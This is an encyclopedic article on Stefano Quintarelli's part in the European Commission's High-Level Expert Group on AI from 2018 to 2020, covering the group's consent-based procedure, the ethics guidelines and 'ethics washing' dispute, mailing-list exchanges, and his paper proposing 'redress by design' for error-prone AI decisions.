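# Stefano Quintarelli in the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018–2020

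## The expert group and Quintarelli's place in it, June 2018 to January 2019

In June 2018 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, appointed 52 people to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG, "the expert group") to advise it on AI. Over two years the group collectively wrote and published Ethics Guidelines (April 2019), Policy and Investment Recommendations (June 2019) and an assessment list that organisations can use to check their own AI systems (final version 2020). Stefano Quintarelli was one of the 52, and he later defended the group in public when fellow members criticised it.

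Quintarelli, born in 1965, is an Italian internet entrepreneur. He ran the digital division of the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* until 2012. As a member of the Italian parliament from 2013 to 2018, he proposed a bill on "device neutrality", the principle that people may run the software they choose on the devices they own. From 2014 he chaired the steering committee of the Agency for Digital Italy, the government body that oversees the digitisation of the public administration. *europa.eu AI* (2018), a blog's copy of the Commission's list of members from July 2018, lists him in that role. By December the group listed him under the firm Garden Ventures instead.

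### Mandate, membership and legal standing

The Commission wanted Europe to adopt AI faster while keeping its risks in check, and it announced a European AI strategy on 25 April 2018. Köszegi (2019), a member of the expert group, wrote in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* that Europe was competing with the United States and China and needed to build on its strengths while limiting the dangers to fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) gives a further reason, the wish for an "ethical level playing field" across the member states.

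In March 2018, before the strategy came out, the European Commission published its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, with a deadline of 9 April. The group was to write ethics guidelines for AI and recommendations on future AI policy. It was also to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone who signed up, and gather its members' views. Sitting members of national parliaments could not apply, but the rule did not exclude Quintarelli because his legislature ended in March.

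The call was for up to 30 members, but the Commission appointed 52. In slides for the European Parliament, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, himself a member, counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society (Metzinger, 2019). The Commission reimbursed members' travel but did not pay them. When the names came out on 14 June, Nardelli shared the news on the public mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, and congratulated Quintarelli (Nardelli, 2018, *EC Names AI "High Level Expert Group"*). Another subscriber bet that Quintarelli would find the group more stimulating than the Italian parliament.

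The group's advice was not binding. In a footnote to the call, the European Commission had written that the content of the deliverables would not commit it to any specific follow-up. The group also had no power over companies or member states. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reproduces the group's entry in the Commission's register of expert groups, which gives its type as "Informal, Temporary" but lists helping the Commission to prepare legislative proposals among its tasks.

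The AI HLEG's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* required the group's 52 members to adopt documents by "consensus" as far as possible. If it came to a vote, a simple majority sufficed, and members who voted against or abstained could have a summary of their reasons annexed to the document. Quintarelli has since described the group's practice as decision by consent, a word that the rules do not use. Under consent, a text is adopted without a vote if nobody has a significant objection to it.

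Consensus in the strong sense requires every member to agree with the text, whereas consent only requires that no member object seriously enough to stop it. A member may think a paragraph weak, or want it worded differently, and still let it pass, so a sentence in one of the group's documents is poor evidence of what Quintarelli, or any other single member, believed. As written, the rules gave members the right to annex a dissent only if the group held a vote, so a member who disagreed under consent had no such right unless somebody first called for one.

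### Quintarelli in the group's papers

The group first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018, without Quintarelli. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) lists him among the eight members who sent apologies; the other 44 attended. The meeting divided the work between two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for the recommendations. Nozha Boujemaa, of the French computing institute Inria, later chaired the first, and Barry O'Sullivan, of University College Cork, the second.

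It is hard to establish what Quintarelli did in the following months, because the group's deliberations were confidential under its rules and officials summarised discussions without attaching names to opinions. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018), for instance, reports that "some experts" preferred the word "trustworthy" to "trusted", arguing that makers of AI have to earn trust by showing good results. That preference prevailed, since the December draft uses the term "Trustworthy AI" throughout, but nobody who was not there can tell who first voiced it.

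The names that survive are those of the rapporteurs, who led the drafting of each part. The AI HLEG (2018) listed two for every sub-group, from core values to funding and regulation, for its meeting in Helsinki on 8 October, and Quintarelli was not one of them. He was not on the AI HLEG (2018) agenda for 8 November either. His absence from the lists of rapporteurs shows only that he did not lead a sub-group. In its slides for the November meeting, the AI HLEG (2018) asked every member to join the core writing teams of two sub-groups, so he presumably wrote for some part of the two documents, but the slides do not list who joined which team. The European Commission's *AI Alliance Assembly programme*, one of the few later records of him, lists him next to O'Sullivan among the speakers at a round of workshops. That is too little to place him in a working group, and these papers contain no intervention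 under his name.

### The draft of December 2018

On 18 December 2018 the group released its first text, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (AI HLEG, 2018), an early version of the Ethics Guidelines published the following April. It carried a notice that the draft did not bind individual members on specific points. The group also wrote that the guidelines were not an official Commission document, had no legal force, and should not replace regulation or deter anyone from making it. Organisations would be able to endorse the final version voluntarily.

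In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components. An AI system should have an "ethical purpose", meaning it respects fundamental rights, existing law and certain core principles. It should also be technically robust, because even well-meant systems can do harm if their makers lack technical mastery. The group developed this framework in three steps, each more concrete than the last.

The first chapter derives principles from the rights in the EU treaties. The group gives the example of human dignity, from which it derives the principle of autonomy: because every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives. Informed consent is one way of putting that freedom into practice. The other four principles are doing good, doing no harm, justice, and "explicability", which covers the intelligibility of a system and the accountability of those behind it. The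 second chapter turns the principles into ten requirements, including accountability, human oversight, privacy, robustness and transparency. The third chapter is a preliminary assessment list, which includes the question "Who is accountable if things go wrong?" and another about whether a self-learning system has a stop button. The group planned to adapt the list to four cases in the final version: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling by law enforcement.

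The October plan included a sub-group on "Red Lines", uses of AI that are ruled out whatever their benefits. In the December draft, the corresponding section had the milder heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". It covered identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, scoring citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and speculative long-term matters such as artificial consciousness. The members stated above the list that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raise concerns, and they repeated the notice above the long-term matters, which they called highly controversial. They asked the public for views on both.

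The consultation was due to end on 18 January 2019, according to Research Professional News' *Input sought on AI ethics* (2018). But it ended on 1 February, with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Officials also met religious and non-confessional organisations on 9 January to discuss the draft, according to a European Commission report (2019).

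### The exchange on the Nexa list

Quintarelli's messages from these weeks survive on the Nexa mailing list. He and Ugo Pagallo were both trustees (*garanti*) of the centre. On the day of publication, De Martin (2018) joked in *European expert group seeks feedback on draft ethics guidelines* that he had made the announcement before Quintarelli.

Pagallo answered within the hour. He wrote in Italian that, "without any malice", he noticed that the whole fourth part of the document drew heavily on AI4People, and that the requests for comments only began after AI4People's five principles. AI4People was a project on the ethics of AI whose 13 authors, including Pagallo, had published a framework in the journal *Minds and Machines* earlier in 2018. They had grouped several dozen existing principles under four headings familiar from medical ethics and added explicability as a fifth. Quintarelli replied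 in a single line that there were intersections between the two groups.

Both men were right. Four of AI4People's 13 authors (Luciano Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi) also belonged to the expert group. The AI HLEG openly credited the five principles to AI4People in the text and named all 13 authors in a footnote. Pagallo's remark about the comments was slightly stronger than the draft supports. The group welcomed input on the whole draft, but its first specific request for views comes directly after the five principles. The overlap in membership explains how the principles got into the draft, but it does not show that the other 48 members examined them closely, and adoption by consent would not have required them to.

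A longer exchange followed in January. Quintarelli had called on Twitter for an Italian contribution to the consultation, and Giacomo Tesio, another subscriber, responded with a long critique of the draft. Tesio argued that "do no harm" should rank above the other principles, as in medicine, rather than stand in tension with "do good". He found the passage on accountability too weak because it mentioned compensation and apologies but not prison. He also wanted a clear statement that software cannot relieve a human being of legal responsibility. This last complaint was partly unfair, because the group had written under the principle of autonomy that AI must not undermine human responsibility, though it specified no penalty.

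On the morning of 8 January Tesio added the objection that Quintarelli chose to answer. The draft opens with the three pillars of the Commission's AI strategy, the first of which is to increase public and private investment in AI "to boost its uptake". Tesio asked how anyone can treat a technology objectively and judge its proper uses while assuming that its adoption has to be maximised. He argued that public money for AI is taken from something else, and he had schools in mind. He also wrote that people who worry so much about bias in AI avoid examining their own.

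Quintarelli replied that the text was not a decision but an input to those who decide on policy. Tesio agreed, but said that people would treat it as authoritative, like earlier inputs with the same bias, and that it could only lead to lax regulation. He suggested the opposite default, borrowed from Unix file permissions, which would forbid all use of opaque systems on data about humans and then allow specific applications once serious studies had proved their benefits and made their side effects clear. "Going to Rome costs 80 euros", Quintarelli answered, and it is then up to the head of the family to weigh that option among the others. Tesio wrote that he did not follow the comparison, since in this case politics seemed already to have decided where to go and whom to leave behind. The thread, which De Martin had started, ends with that message.

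On the formal question Quintarelli was right, and Tesio granted it at once. The comparison is weaker. The fare to Rome is the same whether or not the person who looks it up wants to travel. The draft contains judgements about the journey itself: the AI HLEG took it as given that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks" and described its aim as a climate favourable to innovation and uptake. The Commission had encouraged this from the start. At the first meeting its deputy director-general Khalil Rouhana told members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in AI investment and had to catch up, and named a goal of 20 billion euros a year after 2020. (Quintarelli's side of the argument amounts to a few short lines in an email thread, so it would be unwise to read a whole theory of expert advice into it.)

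Tesio overstated his case in another respect. People who favour AI in general can still find a particular use of it harmful, and the Commission asked the group to look for such uses under its third pillar, an ethical and legal framework. At the first meeting, members had already raised the need for limits, for example on military systems. But the group could hardly ask whether the money would do more good in schools, because its mandate started from the assumption that Europe should invest in AI.

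Tesio had the stronger argument about the group's authority. The Commission had said in its call that the group's recommendations would feed into policy, and in April 2019 it issued its own communication on the revised guidelines. His prediction of lax regulation is harder to judge. In 2024 the European Union adopted a binding AI Act that bans some uses outright, but not the general prohibition with exceptions that he had proposed.

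## The Ethics Guidelines of April 2019 and the dispute over "ethics washing"

The expert group published the final Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019. Nathalie Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how the text changed after the December draft. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew the process first-hand and had a stake in defending it.

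The group now defined Trustworthy AI by three components instead of two: AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. The draft had combined obeying the law and respecting ethical principles in a single component. Many commenters objected that this blurred the two and, at worst, looked like "ethics washing", the use of ethics as a substitute for binding rules. (Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* had used the term in its subtitle in 2018.) The group set up a small legal task force to go through the text and remove that impression.

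The group kept four of the draft's five principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It dropped "do good", which Smuha counts among the most controversial points in the discussions. It also cut the ten requirements to seven, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists as human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

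The transparency requirement follows from explicability, and the group divided it into traceability, explainability and communication. A company building a system to judge loan applications would ask whether the system records the data and steps behind each refusal (traceability), whether the bank can give a rejected applicant a reason she can follow (explainability), and whether she knows she is dealing with a machine (communication). In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta point out that a more explainable system may be less accurate. The group asked for explainable decisions only "to the extent possible".

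A trial checklist turned all seven requirements into questions of this kind. The group had wanted to test it on a few real cases before publication, but the Commission's timetable did not allow for that. So the members proposed a public trial, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and informed the final assessment list of 2020.

The group also added a section on trade-offs because commenters had asked what to do when principles conflict. The section said that developers should weigh the principles against each other and document the result, but that some rights, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". The group wrote that an AI system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

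### Metzinger's criticism

By the next day, Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher in the group, had published *Ethics washing made in Europe* in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best text in the world on the subject. He wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

His most concrete complaint concerned the red lines. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define what nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. He said the industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable"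 appears in the final version. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, particularly blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, for the removal of "red lines". Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Metzinger also rejected the group's central term. In passages reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argues that good, robust AI would only make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically.

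The group answered this objection in the final text, since others had raised it too. It wrote that trustworthiness concerns the people and processes around a system as well as the system itself. By that definition, the AI of Metzinger's untrustworthy company would not be trustworthy, however robust it was. But the company would complete the checklist itself, and the voluntary guidelines do not require it to show anyone the answers.

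Metzinger also wrote that the talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, with ethics debates serving as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Tesio had voiced a similar suspicion on the Nexa list in January, but Metzinger went further and accused companies of cultivating such debates to postpone or prevent legislation. He repeated the accusation to university leaders in Paris, as Times Higher Education reported, and urged universities to take control of the discussion away from the industry. He wanted binding, enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy instead of voluntary ethics.

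### Quintarelli's nine points

On the afternoon of 10 April De Martin posted the opening of Metzinger's article to the Nexa list. Quintarelli replied fifteen minutes later, in Italian. Many of its statements, he wrote, were "trivially false and offensive". He did not say which ones. He turned instead to the group's method, on which he had spoken to the Italian community in Brussels the evening before, and made nine points:

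1. The group included voices from many kinds of stakeholder.
2. It worked by consent and wrote the whole document that way. It voted only once, on a point that was not central, because time was short.
3. Members had complete freedom, and had even changed the goal from "trusted AI" to "trustworthy AI".
4. The rules of procedure contained the usual secrecy clause, to protect the experts, and Metzinger had not respected it in other articles and interviews.
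5. Nobody had ever raised these criticisms inside the group while it was working. They appeared only in the press, on the day the guidelines came out.
6. Members had ample room to contest the wording, and once spent two hours changing a "must" into a "should".
7. Every member could register a dissenting opinion. Nobody asked to, Metzinger included.
8. Every member could decline to sign the document and still go on working in the group. Nobody did, Metzinger included.
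9. Metzinger once turned up to the group's work with a film crew.

Later that afternoon Quintarelli accused Metzinger of having knowingly broken formal and ethical commitments to the other members. He added that the document could certainly be better, and that there were at least 52 opinions on how, but that this was part of working in a group of independent people. He cited the paragraph on autonomous weapons as proof of their independence. He wrote that defence was outside the European Union's competence, and so outside the group's mandate, but the members had decided to include the paragraph anyway.

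Nardelli thanked Quintarelli for the eyewitness account. He agreed that it seemed off-key to sign a document without recording dissent and then criticise it, though he could see that some people might think this a more effective way to fight for a cause. He asked whether the group really had removed first "non-negotiable" and then "red lines", as Metzinger described. Quintarelli answered that evening that, as far as he remembered, nobody had recorded any dissent on the two phrases. He said the group had chosen the wording by consent from several options, after a few minutes of discussion.

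### The red lines

In his answer to Nardelli, Quintarelli did not deny that the words had disappeared. The group's own papers also fit Metzinger's account of how the wording changed, since "critical concerns" had already replaced "Red Lines" by December. Who wanted the change and how much it mattered remain in dispute. Metzinger and Pachl described pressure from industry, while Quintarelli described fifty people trying out one word after another until they settled on one.

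Their memories of the time involved differ, but both can be accurate. Metzinger was talking about several workshops on what the red lines should be, and Quintarelli about a discussion of two phrases. A short discussion could mean that nobody cared much about the phrases, or that those who did could already see that they would not get them accepted.

Quintarelli also cited the two hours spent on "must" and "should" as proof that members could contest every sentence. It is good proof of that, but the result was a weaker sentence. He did not say which sentence it was or who wanted it changed, so readers who already believe that the group watered the text down will find no reason in the story to change their minds.

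The need for consensus probably made such outcomes more likely. Smuha points out that it prevented any camp from imposing its views on the others, but a camp could still weaken a sentence by objecting until the others accepted something milder. Red lines are especially vulnerable to this, because a ban stops being a red line once it has enough exceptions for everyone to accept it.

It is less certain whether that camp was industry. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 of the 52 members as industry representatives, including those from lobbying associations, and four as experts in ethics. Pachl told them that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, by Digitaleurope and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Quintarelli's first point, that the group included many kinds of stakeholder, does not address a complaint about their proportions.

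Smuha writes, however, that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Her examples are the "do good" principle and the long-term risks of AI, and Klöver and Fanta's own reporting supports her on the second. They report that the members who threatened to withdraw over the passage on long-term risks were two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi. The group reduced the passage to a footnote recording that some members regarded artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks, while many others considered this unrealistic. Metzinger lost that argument too, but he can hardly blame industry alone. For the red lines, the evidence of industry pressure consists of his and Pachl's accounts.

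The paragraph on autonomous weapons shows independence from the Commission, because the members went beyond what it had asked of them. The AI HLEG had already included it in the December draft, where it supported a European Parliament resolution calling for a common, legally binding position on such weapons and wrote that human beings must remain responsible for all casualties. But Metzinger's complaint was mainly about industry, so independence from the Commission does not rebut it. He and Bergmann had wanted research on these weapons listed as off limits. The group kept the weapons among its critical concerns, and noted in the draft that they might also reduce collateral damage.

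### Dissent inside the group

Quintarelli's claim that nobody had raised the criticisms internally is too broad. The members had publicly acknowledged in the December draft that they disagreed about the critical concerns. According to Smuha, they argued about the long-term risks until the last hour of the last meeting before adoption.

Olle Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician who was not a member of the group, wrote in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, that he and Metzinger had worked together on text for the guidelines towards the end of the process. None of it made the final version. Häggström was not neutral, since he shared Metzinger's disappointment and endorsed the charge of ethics washing. He also didn't say what the text was about or whether the whole group ever saw it. But he published the post the day before Quintarelli's message,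 so he wasn't responding to Quintarelli's claim, and his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Metzinger raised his objections only in the newspapers.

Quintarelli may have meant only that Metzinger never told his colleagues that they were taking part in ethics washing or that their central term was nonsense. Neither Smuha nor Häggström contradicts that. The group did discuss the danger of ethics washing, but Smuha traces that discussion to the public consultation.

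Quintarelli's claims about signing and dissent are better supported. Smuha confirms that every member signed and that nobody wrote a dissenting opinion. Quintarelli and Smuha both describe dissent as a right open to every member, although the written rules tied it to a vote. This difference does not help Metzinger's case much, because he could have withheld his consent and forced a vote, or refused to sign.

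That does not mean Metzinger had to keep quiet afterwards. Smuha notes that the first page of the guidelines includes a statement that members do not necessarily agree with every sentence. Metzinger wrote in a single article that the text was the best in the world and still not good enough, which gave him reason both to sign it and to criticise it. Whether he should first have given his colleagues a written dissent is a question of manners, or perhaps of loyalty, and Nardelli sided with Quintarelli on it.

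The complaint about confidentiality is more serious, because the rules did make the deliberations confidential. Metzinger had told journalists what industry members pressed for in the closed meetings, and Pachl had gone further by naming one of them. Quintarelli himself described the single vote and the two-hour debate on a public mailing list. He did not attribute any position in those debates to anyone, as a Chatham House-type rule requires, though he did tell the list what Metzinger had failed to do in the meetings. He also accused Metzinger of knowingly breaking the commitments, but offered no evidence that Metzinger knew he was breaking them. Nothing confirms or refutes the claim about the film crew, which has no bearing on the quality of the guidelines.

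### Did the guidelines buy time?

Metzinger's largest claim, that industry uses ethics to delay law, is a judgment about motives that Quintarelli's nine points do not address. Klöver and Fanta report some support for it. In November 2018 the group broke off its discussion of legislation because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time. Work on the guidelines therefore delayed work on the law, though only by some months, and Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, had no reason to regret this. However, Klöver and Fanta attribute the interruption to the deadline, which the Commission had set.

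Smuha replies that much European law already applied to AI, that nobody had declared a moratorium on new rules, and that the Commission had asked the same group to advise on legislation in its second document. She thinks it is misplaced to blame the members for writing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them. This is a fair defence of the members, but it doesn't explain why the Commission wanted voluntary ethics first and advice on the law second.

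In the summer of 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper for consultation. Two months later Metzinger and another ethicist from the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Metzinger had earlier accused the group of ethics washing, but he was now defending its advice against the Commission. The Commission proposed a binding AI Act in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ethics debate replaced regulation, though the debate may have delayed it.

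### Tesio's reply

Tesio was the only person on the Nexa list who responded to Quintarelli's remark that much of the article was false. He discussed the text of the guidelines rather than the nine points. He conceded that Metzinger had ignored a sentence in which the group calls the document a starting point for discussion, and he thought it was an excellent one. But he considered Metzinger's objections important if anyone treated the document as final or authoritative.

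The group had written that AI systems should not "unjustifiably" coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and Tesio asked who decides when manipulation is justified. He also questioned the words "to the extent possible" in the principle of explicability, arguing that if a decision cannot be explained, someone has surely violated the principle. He acknowledged that the passages on responsibility had grown since the draft, but argued that human responsibility must always be identifiable, and he agreed with Metzinger that only people can be trustworthy. He considered the absence of non-negotiable principles a serious gap, reasonable only if the aim was to widen the debate about what they should be.

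An account of procedure cannot answer this objection, since fifty people can follow fair rules and still produce a vague text. Tesio and Metzinger did overstate it, however. Metzinger had told Klöver and Fanta, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document", but under the section on trade-offs, human dignity is exempt from any balancing and developers should stop where no acceptable trade-off exists. The guidelines do lack a list of forbidden uses. Developers who want to build a system for scoring citizens will find a warning in them, but must decide for themselves whether dignity is at stake.

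Tesio's condition about authority also turned out to matter. The Commission has about 700 expert groups, and according to Smuha their reports rarely become the subject of a formal Commission communication. The Commission issued one on the Ethics Guidelines the day they appeared, encouraging everyone who develops or uses AI to apply the seven requirements. Tesio ended his message by asking Quintarelli what he thought, but the thread contains no reply.

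## The Recommendations of June 2019 and Quintarelli's case for redress by design

On 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the Ethics Guidelines, the expert group published its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. It addressed them to the EU institutions and the member states, whereas the guidelines were for anyone who develops or uses AI. The introduction divides the 33 recommendations between the areas where AI should do good (society, companies, the public sector and research) and the means of achieving this, such as data, skills, regulation and funding.

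Many of the recommendations concern industrial policy. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), mentions earmarked investment, help for small companies and alliances of firms, researchers and public bodies in strategic sectors. The group also suggested that companies working for the state should hand back data of general public interest. For research, it wanted a European roadmap, more laboratories and measures against a brain drain, according to Science|Business' *Commission-appointed panel publishes recommendations for artificial intelligence research* (2019). It also asked the EU to make following the ethics guidelines, which were otherwise voluntary, a condition of EU funding for AI projects.

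### Surveillance, scoring and new rules

The press took more interest in surveillance. The group acknowledged that governments might be tempted to "secure society" with a pervasive AI system, and called this "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019). This wording leaves a loophole, since any government can claim that its own system stops short of the extreme. ALLAI, an organisation founded by members of the group, lists refraining from "disproportionate and mass surveillance" among the most eye-catching points in the *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Engadget's *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019) reports that the group also wanted tight regulation of AI that looks for threats to national security.

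The group was blunter about scoring and asked for a ban on AI-enabled scoring of individuals on a mass scale. *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, by James Vincent of The Verge and republished by the digital rights organisation Access Now, counted this among the document's few concrete proposals. Vincent found it unclear whether the group also meant scoring by insurers, lenders and social media platforms. EU legislators later had to settle this question in the AI Act. Its ban, in force since February 2025, applies only under several conditions and leaves many kinds of scoring lawful, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

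Companies would also have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) describes this as "mandatory self-identification". The group had included the same idea in a voluntary checklist that April.

The group proposed that the EU first map and evaluate the existing rules relevant to AI, and then regulate according to risk. Under this approach, obligations grow with the harm a system could do, so a program that recommends films would face few and one that helps decide on parole would face many. For specifically risky AI, the group recommended the precautionary principle, which allows a regulator to restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. This is a small step towards the default Tesio had proposed on the Nexa list in January, which was to forbid opaque systems until studies showed their benefits.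 According to Inside Privacy, the group also asked policymakers to consider a compulsory Trustworthy AI assessment for systems that significantly affect human lives. It recommended that they also consider whether data protection law might be too rigid about researchers' access to public data, and too weak because it leaves non-personal data outside the duties of transparency and explanation.

The group wrote that the EU should consider setting up "an institutional structure" for Trustworthy AI "to fill an existing governance gap". Quintarelli quoted two of the structure's proposed missions in a thread that De Martin (2019) started on the Nexa list the day after publication. The first was to advise the EU institutions on their framework for AI and help them implement it. The second was to "oversee politically defined system-wide targets" for applications that can significantly affect individuals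 and society, weighing benefits as well as risks.

### A system without a defect

The phrase about targets is hard to understand on its own, but a paper from the same year, *AI: profili etici* ("AI: ethical aspects"), explains what such targets could be for. It derives practical obligations for AI from the Italian constitution, the EU's charter of rights and two United Nations texts. Francesco Corea, Fabio Fossa, Andrea Loreggia and Salvatore Sapienza wrote it under the supervision of Quintarelli, who is the first of the five named authors. The team worked by consent, the method Quintarelli says the expert group used, and states that its members do not necessarily agree with every sentence. The paper is therefore better evidence of his thinking than anything the expert group's 52 members signed, though any given sentence may not reflect his own view.

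Its central argument starts with the example of a driver who is fined after a speed camera records them exceeding the limit. The driver can appeal, but has to prove that the fine was wrong. The authors accept this reversal of the usual burden of proof because the camera is a deterministic device that somebody has configured, certified and checked, so if it has no defect, the driver was speeding.

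By contrast, an AI system that classifies people or their behaviour is a statistical engine, and it produces wrong predictions even when it is working properly. The authors give the example of a system that is right 98% of the time. At that rate, a million decisions would include 20,000 wrong ones, a figure the authors do not give. They consider it inappropriate to call these mistakes, because the system is doing what its makers built it to do. In those cases, however, a person is found guilty of something she did not do, or is refused a service she is entitled to.

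A person affected by a decision may have no usable way to object. There may be no appeal procedure, or the procedure may be too slow, too expensive or out of reach for some people. Even a successful appeal may come too late to undo the consequences, for instance if the decision has led to public blame that has spread online.

The comparison between speed cameras and AI systems needs some correction. Speed cameras also make measurement errors, which is why authorities commonly subtract a tolerance before issuing a fine. Calling AI systems "non-deterministic" is slightly inaccurate, since many trained classifiers always give the same answer for the same input. The two still differ because a camera measures what the law forbids, whereas a classifier infers it from patterns in earlier cases, and some people fit the pattern without having broken the law. This difference is enough to support the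 argument, because a certificate that the classifier works as intended is little evidence that a particular person is guilty.

### The copyright filter

The authors propose redress by design, modelled on privacy by design, the principle that engineers should build data protection into a system from the start. Under redress by design, designers of a system that makes decisions about people should plan from the start how to find, check and correct wrong decisions. They could use redundancy, a second system, an alternative procedure or an ombudsman. Where possible, the corrections should also improve the system's predictions.

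They work through one example, the filters that new copyright rules were about to require of video platforms. A filter compares each upload with a database of protected material. Because the penalties for letting infringing videos through are high, the authors expect platforms to favour recall (the share of infringing videos that the filter catches) over precision (the share of caught videos that infringe). A platform can raise recall by blocking anything doubtful, but this lowers precision.

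A filter that is right 98% of the time can still block more lawful videos than infringing ones, as a calculation not in the paper shows. Suppose people upload a million videos, 1% of them infringe copyright, and the filter is wrong about 2% of both the lawful and the infringing ones. It blocks 9,800 of the 10,000 infringing videos, but also 19,800 of the 990,000 lawful ones. About two thirds of the blocked videos are then lawful, so treating flagged uploaders as guilty until they prove otherwise would be wrong in most cases.

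The uploader could complain to a national authority, which in Italy might be the communications regulator AGCOM, but the authors predict that many people would find this too slow or complicated. They liken the process to a court of first instance in which a machine known to err decides that someone has broken the law. The damage may look marginal across society, but for the person whose video disappears, it is a complete violation of her freedom of expression.

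Their alternative is to publish the flagged video at once if the uploader agrees to link her identity to it, much as people identify themselves by text message to use public Wi-Fi. By agreeing, she takes responsibility for the content. A court can then decide whether the video breaks the law, with the usual procedures and guarantees, and can identify her if it needs to summon her.

The proposal is ingenious because it changes who has to wait. Under the plain filter, a lawful video stays offline until its maker wins an appeal, whereas here it stays online unless a rights holder wins a case, and the burden of proof returns to the accuser. But an infringing film would also stay online in the meantime, and suing thousands of individuals is expensive. If the platform remains liable for these videos, it also has a strong reason not to offer the option, so the legislator would have to move the liability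 to the identified user. The authors write that the user assumes responsibility, but do not say that the platform is released from it.

The loss of anonymity is a bigger problem. In the example above, 19,800 people who have done nothing wrong would have to identify themselves or see their videos blocked. Most would probably not mind, but an employee who has filmed dangerous conditions in a factory while a pop song played on the radio might mind very much, and she would face that choice only because the filter made a mistake.

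Elsewhere, the paper partly addresses this problem by proposing "protected anonymity", under which a speaker stays hidden from pressure groups that might retaliate, while a court can trace her if she has committed a crime. The paper equates this with differential privacy, but in computer science that term means adding random noise to statistics so that nobody can infer one person's data. The text-message comparison fits the proposal, since a phone company knows who holds a number and other users do not. If the uploader's name stays out of public view, the factory worker is safe from her employer until someone obtains a court order or steals the database. She is less safe if the person she has filmed works for the state. The remedy therefore suits copyright disputes between ordinary people and companies better than it suits political speech.

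It also depends on the platform being able to publish a video now and easily take it down later. Many other decisions are harder to reverse. A bank that has refused a loan can't sensibly pay out the money and let a court decide afterwards whether the applicant deserved it. For such cases the authors offer only the general list of means and, in another section, a right to ask for an entirely human decision where the outcome could significantly affect someone's life. That right would help the applicant only if the bank employee were willing to overrule the machine.

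### Friction, targets and weapons

Redress deals with one wronged person at a time. The paper's other proposals concern what happens when a system takes decisions about millions.

Police officers who compare photographs of suspects by eye can get through a few tens of thousands of people, while software can search many millions. Quintarelli and colleagues point out that the constitution's drafters could only have had human searches in mind when they laid down which intrusions need a basis in statute. Without the limits of human effort, a check that used to be the exception may become the rule, although no one has changed the law. Quintarelli and colleagues therefore suggest introducing friction, deliberate obstacles that slow a system down where its scale does harm, including in the spread of fake news. They do not specify the obstacles, but a cap on the number of searches or a judge's approval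 for each one would fit.

This gives a reason for concern about surveillance that the expert group's phrase about "extreme levels" does not. By the paper's argument, the danger begins earlier, when searching everyone becomes as cheap as searching a few. A government could reach that point with a system that nobody would call extreme.

The paper also calls for an authority to monitor error rates. It would ensure that wrong predictions by systems without a defect are identified, measured and classified, and that they stay within targets set by democratic decision. The paper compares AI with medicines and with driver assistance, which may cause some fatal accidents while greatly reducing the total. Some systems might need tests before they go on sale. The authority would also inform politicians about new problems, apply their decisions and help companies assess risks.

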